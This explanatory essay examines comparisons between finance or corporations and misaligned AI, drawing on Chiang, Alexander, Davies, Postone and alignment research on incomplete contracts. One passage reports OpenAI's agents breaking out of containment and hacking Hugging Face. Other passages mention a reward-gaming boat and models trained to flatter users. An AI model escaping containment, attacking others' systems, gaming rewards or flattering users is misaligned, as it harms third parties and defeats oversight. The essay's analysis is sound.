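Even if warnings about AI are projection, learning this only removes a piece of evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is unsafe, and then an engineer warns you about it. If engineers like this one warn people about 90 per cent of unsafe bridges and 30 per cent of safe ones, the chance rises to 25 per cent. You then learn that this engineer was once in a bad accident and now warns everybody about every bridge. The warning is no longer evidence, so the chance returns to 10 per cent, not to zero. Alexander also points out that Silicon Valley billionaires took up the worry about AI only after Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed it.

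Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only to illuminate it. This reading fits much of the essay, and one reader sensibly suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI. But Chiang also said that the executives' fears weren't evidence of a real threat, which is a claim about AI. Another reader noted that Alexander hadn't shown AI is dangerous, only that Chiang's argument gave no reason to think it safe. Alexander replied that he would respond to an argument about AI itself when Chiang made one.

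Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes a 2021 essay in which Chiang examined the idea that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. He found it less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions. Whether or not he was right, people can check this argument against what AI systems go on to do, which they can't do with a diagnosis of Elon Musk.

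Living with one inhuman system doesn't protect anyone from another. Yet Farrell, in a step much like Chiang's first, argues that anyone who understands that markets and bureaucracies are already vast, inhuman systems can stop worrying about a future takeover by machines. In his view, such fantasies reflect the people who imagine them more than the world.

### "We survived companies"

Other people find the comparison comforting because companies haven't destroyed us. Writers on AI safety call this kind of reasoning the "harmless supernova fallacy". An example is arguing that a supernova near the Earth would be manageable because governments have managed hydrogen bombs, which also release energy by fusing atoms. The likeness is real, but a supernova is so much bigger that the experience with bombs is useless.

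The comparison can mislead people about how strong an AI's opposition would be. A company has always had to deal with rivals, governments and newspapers whose staff think about as fast and as well as its own. Nobody knows whether that would be true of an advanced AI. If two companies each grow by 10 per cent a year and one is eight weeks ahead, it is about 1.5 per cent larger than the other. If two AI systems each doubled their abilities every week, the same lead would make one 256 times as capable as the other. AI systems may never improve that quickly, but we can't judge that from experience with companies, because no company has ever done so.

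Saying that "we" have survived corporations also leaves out their victims. The Royal African Company, chartered by an English king in the seventeenth century, carried well over 100,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic, and many of its captives did not survive.

A related mistake is to draw conclusions from a label. A large company is superhuman at designing airliners, so in a sense it is a superintelligence. Someone who accepts this label may then assume that companies are as dangerous as a superintelligent machine, or that the machine would be as manageable as a company. Alexander calls this the noncentral fallacy. His example is calling Martin Luther King a criminal, which is true because King broke the law, but invites people to feel about him as they feel about muggers.

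### Investors' money as a cause of dangerous AI

People arguing about whether capitalism resembles a dangerous AI can overlook the possibility that capitalism is helping to build one. That could be true even if the two are not alike.

Suppose a company can release a new model three months early by skipping some safety tests. This earns it an extra $5 billion and adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is only $1 billion, so skipping the tests gives them an expected net gain of $4 billion.

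Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and governments have often dealt with externalities successfully. For example, a city can measure the smoke from a factory and fine the owner. A disaster caused by AI would be much harder to prevent this way, because the damage could cross every border, the profits would come before the damage, and experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

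Competition makes restraint even harder. A company that takes the extra three months may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. An engineer who resigns in protest slows the work only by the difference in skill between them and their replacement. So everyone involved might prefer to slow down and yet keep racing, as the trading firms do with their microwave links. One solution would be to let AI companies agree to slow down together. Competition law usually forbids such agreements, for the good reason that companies use them to raise prices. A cartel of AI companies could also become dangerously powerful.

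Sanders and Schneier want people to distinguish technological problems from economic ones. They imagine an AI assistant for doctors, which could give each doctor more time with patients. The managers of the practice could instead give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The market's incentives determine which happens, since the software is the same in both cases. They also point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built using public computers, hydroelectric power and data they had confirmed they were allowed to use. It shows that AI developers don't have to depend on private investors, although no public project has matched the leading companies' models.

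Their line between the two kinds of problem is less clear than it sounds. They class flattery by AI models as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that flatter users, and the obvious reason is that pleased users come back. One of Alexander's readers argued more directly that if the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI care mainly about money, then making companies care about other things is part of making AI safe.

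Someone who argues that investors' money can make AI dangerous can't also dismiss the fear of AI as projection, because that can be true only if AI is capable of being dangerous.

### Who gets the blame?

"The system did it" is a convenient excuse for the people who run the system. Houser took the term "accountability sink" from Dan Davies, a former bank regulator. In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines it as a mechanism that creates a decision no identifiable person owns.

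Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer $35. The clerk agrees that the charge is wrong, but the software won't allow a refund. The programmers followed a policy written by a committee that has never heard of the customer. *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies's book, says in a passage quoted by the web essay *Accountability sinks* that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this rule, the committee is accountable and the clerk isn't. But the customer can complain only to the clerk, so the committee never finds out that its policy is bad.

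The rule also separates two groups of people in Steinbeck's novel. The men who came to evict the farmers probably couldn't have changed the bank's decision, but its directors could have. If the bank is seen as a monster that nobody controls, the directors have the same excuse as those men.

Davies doesn't want to get rid of every accountability sink. He set out to write about how terrible managers were, then realised that a complicated society can't have an individual make and answer for every decision. A judge who follows a written law instead of a personal opinion is also using an accountability sink, and most people want judges to work that way.

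Davies told Salon that the market is "a fantastic accountability sink", because politicians can blame the bond market for their own choices. A finance minister who wants to cut pensions might say that investors have left no alternative. Investors may well insist that the government borrow less, but it could raise taxes instead of cutting pensions, and most bondholders would be just as sure of getting their money back.

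Houser applies the idea to AI companies, using an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot for itself and the world. Houser thinks this description made a company's negligence sound like the discovery of a mysterious creature. She says OpenAI's security was suspiciously lax, and the agents' messages read like hackers' talk because the programs were designed to imitate it.

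Houser is right that the agents' independence doesn't excuse the company. If a dog chooses to bite a visitor, its owner may still have to pay. But Houser makes it sound as though either the agent acted by itself or the company is to blame. Both can be true, and regulators need to know about both, because an agent that can find its own way out of a test may also do so at a more careful company.

Naming a system can also help people change it. According to the catalogue description of Davies (2024), *The unaccountability machine*, Stafford Beer argued in the 1950s for treating organisations as artificial intelligences, able to take decisions that differ from what their members intend. He wanted to run them better. New Books Network's *The Unaccountability Machine* quotes Davies as saying that a system isn't conscious and has no incentives, but responds to things in consistent ways.

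Looking at the system is useful in a case like Wells Fargo because it would have led to the sales targets, and then to the managers who set those targets and could have removed them. Someone who saw only dishonest employees would have kept firing them.

### Finance as an alien power

Calling finance a hostile intelligence invites people to ask who controls it. Antisemites have falsely claimed for well over a century that Jews do. In *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism*, Postone (1980) tried to explain why people found this claim so compelling.

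The social theorist Postone distinguished everyday prejudice against Jews from modern antisemitism, which arose in Europe in the late nineteenth century and whose adherents thought it explained the whole world. Most racists see their victims as inferior, but modern antisemites imagined that Jews had enormous power that was invisible, international and rootless. Postone describes a Nazi poster in which an honest German worker is threatened by a fat British capitalist on one side and a brutal Soviet commissar on the other. Both are puppets, and a Jew looking over the edge of the globe holds their strings.

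His explanation starts from Marx. A loaf of bread is something to eat, and it is also worth $3. A bakery's work has the same two sides, since it makes both bread and a profit. But people tend to see the loaf as just a thing and to think that value, the abstract side, exists only in money. They may then conclude that capitalism consists of money and lending, and that bakeries and factories are natural and wholesome, although a factory owner seeks profit as much as a banker does. That makes it easy to contrast "parasitic" finance with honest industry.

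This would explain how the Nazis could rage against finance while admiring factories and modern machines. Their 1920 programme demanded an end to "interest slavery", and their propaganda contrasted "grasping" capital with "creative" capital. Postone argues that the Nazis turned this contrast into one between races, with Jews standing for everything abstract and destructive about capitalism. Europeans had long associated Jews with money. Jews had also gained civil rights in central Europe just as industry was expanding quickly, and had become visible in growing professions such as journalism and law. Many people still didn't accept Jewish citizens of Germany or France as Germans or French.

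Postone called Nazi antisemitism a "foreshortened" anti-capitalism. The Nazis turned Jews into symbols of capitalism and murdered six million of them, but left capitalism itself in place.

Other writers on the left dispute much of this. Levi, in *Power, Politics, and Personification*, finds the observation that Jews came to personify parts of capitalism compelling, but thinks Postone shows only a parallel between two sets of ideas, not that one produced the other. Levi adds that Postone promises to explain why antisemites also saw Jews behind communism, but hardly returns to it. Damage's *Horror as By-Product* (2025) objects to readings of the Holocaust as economically senseless, because they obscure a brutal, messy and mostly crude operation that depended on Germany's huge war economy. Cosmonaut's *Anti-Postone* (2022) accuses Postone of treating the antisemites' approval of industrial owners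 as approval of industrial workers. But even this critic accepts the only point that the warning about finance depends on, which is that antisemites of the time cast finance as Jewish and unproductive, and set it against productive national industry.

None of this makes O'Reilly, Stross or Chiang antisemitic. They blame rules, companies and incentives, and O'Reilly says that bankers aren't the cause. Still, the image of something inhuman, hidden and everywhere, which once served honest trade and now controls it, closely matches the older antisemitic picture. A reader who already believes in a conspiracy can replace the machine with a group of people. The monster imagery also has a history of prejudice. Farrell compares markets to shoggoths, the shapeless creatures of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and notes that Lovecraft's stories grew partly out of racist fears about immigrants.

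Critics of finance can avoid this without softening their criticism. They can name the organisation and say what it did, as economists did when they showed that a handful of firms win most of the races to trade London shares first. People can check that claim and argue about the remedy, but they can't do either with "finance controls everything". Critics can also stop contrasting bad finance with good industry, since General Electric closed its own factories and a bank that lends a couple money for a house isn't a parasite. And they don't need to assume that somebody gave an order when thousands of investors sell for their own reasons.

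People can see what is wrong with the Nazi poster whatever they think of capitalism, though some of Postone's successors would say this is too simple. According to *Critical Theory and the Critique of Antisemitism*, writers in this tradition hold that the elements of antisemitism are built into existing society, so criticising antisemitism amounts to criticising capitalist society.

### There is no single objective to rewrite

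If finance were an AI with a bad objective, the obvious repair would be to give it a better one. That works for the boat in the lagoon because the people who wrote its reward also owned the program, so they could reward progress around the course instead and retrain it.

No one can change the whole financial system. Company boards decide how to pay executives, regulators decide how much capital banks need, exchanges decide how to process orders, pension trustees choose fund managers, and parliaments set taxes. Each can change something important, but their aims conflict. For example, a regulator who makes banks safer may make mortgages more expensive for poorer buyers. A market may also have no objective to rewrite, and a government that wants it to supply different things will do better to change who has money to spend.

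AI developers can also train many versions of a program, test each one and throw the bad ones away, but a government can't test a new pension law on many copies of a country.

LaCroix and Bengio use the comparison to argue for broad principles over precise rules. They point out that the neural networks behind recent AI can't be rewritten as a short list of rules. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron can be on or off, so ten neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations, each of which can amount to a different rule. The number of combinations grows exponentially as the network gets bigger. They infer, convincingly, that a short list of laws can't capture what society wants from companies either. But their case for broad principles is weaker because a court can't be expected to learn as well as a network. A network gets good at translation by learning from millions of examples, while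 a court may see only a few cases a year on a particular question.

Davies's own proposals don't need a single objective. He wants companies to have less debt, because debt reduces every question to whether the company can pay the interest. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year before interest. If it owes $20 million in interest, its managers can afford to train apprentices who won't be useful for years. If it owes $95 million, they can think about little except the next payment. He also recalls that the economist Herbert Simon treated profit as a constraint on a company, not its goal. A company that has to earn 6 per cent and is earning 8 can keep its apprentices, even if dropping them would bring in 9.

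Someone still has to make companies behave like this. Chiang hoped that they would rethink their priorities by themselves, as people do after a personal shock. In *Corporations are robots, my friend*, a MetaFilter discussion of his essay, one reader replied that this would be good for the world, but that companies' environment discourages it. A company that gives up profit while its rivals don't may lose its investors to them. A law that applies to all companies avoids this problem, at least within one country.

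### Why single out finance?

In 2012, the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested that inhuman systems began taking over about two centuries ago, with the industrial revolution. He meant bureaucracies as well as modern markets. Farrell, who later wrote about shoggoths with Shalizi, also includes democracy among these systems.

He explains why they all look monstrous. People in a medieval village knew the lord who took their grain, even if they hated him, and they mostly traded with neighbours. Such arrangements are easy to understand, but they can't supply a city or organise a health service. Larger systems can, because they reduce what people know to something simpler, such as a price, an entry on a form or a count of votes. Someone who loses a job to a change in prices, falls into the wrong category on a form or belongs to an outvoted minority then faces a huge power they can't understand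 or argue with. Franz Kafka's novels about this feeling are mostly about officials rather than bankers.

DeLong (2024), an economist reviewing Davies's book, adds companies, nations and ideologies to the list. He calls them all "alien leviathans" that boss us around and make us unhappy, but also make us far richer than earlier generations.

Proxies go wrong outside finance too. In the early 2000s, the British government told hospitals in England to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours wouldn't start. One of Alexander's readers argued that misdirected incentives are a problem in any economic system, and are probably worse where the state uses more force.

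The feeling that finance is vast and alien is not evidence that it is misaligned. People feel the same about systems that serve them well, because the feeling comes from size and complexity. There may be good reasons to worry about finance in particular. Unlike votes in an election, influence in a market depends on wealth, and a borrower harmed by a bank usually owns none of its shares. But a majority of voters can also treat a minority badly, and markets sometimes give an unpopular minority a way to earn a living that voters would have refused it. Singling out finance requires comparing it with the alternatives on points like these, and its resemblance to an AI doesn't help with that.

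### What AI researchers learned from contracts

Comparisons between AI and economic life have been more useful when they are narrow. The best example is Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, whose idea LaCroix and Bengio borrowed.

Suppose you hire someone to paint your living room. The contract specifies the colour and the price, but not that the painter must cover the sofa. Any decent painter would cover it anyway, and if yours didn't, a court would probably make them pay for the damage. Custom and law supply the terms missing from the contract. Economists had studied such incomplete contracts for years, and legal scholars urged them to give more attention to the role of custom and law.

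A robot that gets a reward for each square metre of painted wall has no such support. Its designers could add a penalty for paint on the sofa, but that would not cover the carpet or anything else they forgot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on how to build AI systems that, like the painter, can use the surrounding laws and customs to work out what their instructions leave out. A later proposal that cites them, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), suggests that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach if they had time to bargain.

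Both cases arise because nobody can foresee everything they ought to ask for. The comparison works because they share this cause, and it doesn't require a bank to be an AI or the financial system to want anything.

It also carries over an unsolved problem, which is how to get someone to act on what they know others want. The painter knows that the sofa matters and has reasons to protect it, such as pride in the work and fear of a lawsuit. Employees at Wells Fargo knew that customers didn't want accounts they had never asked for, but many of them opened the accounts anyway.
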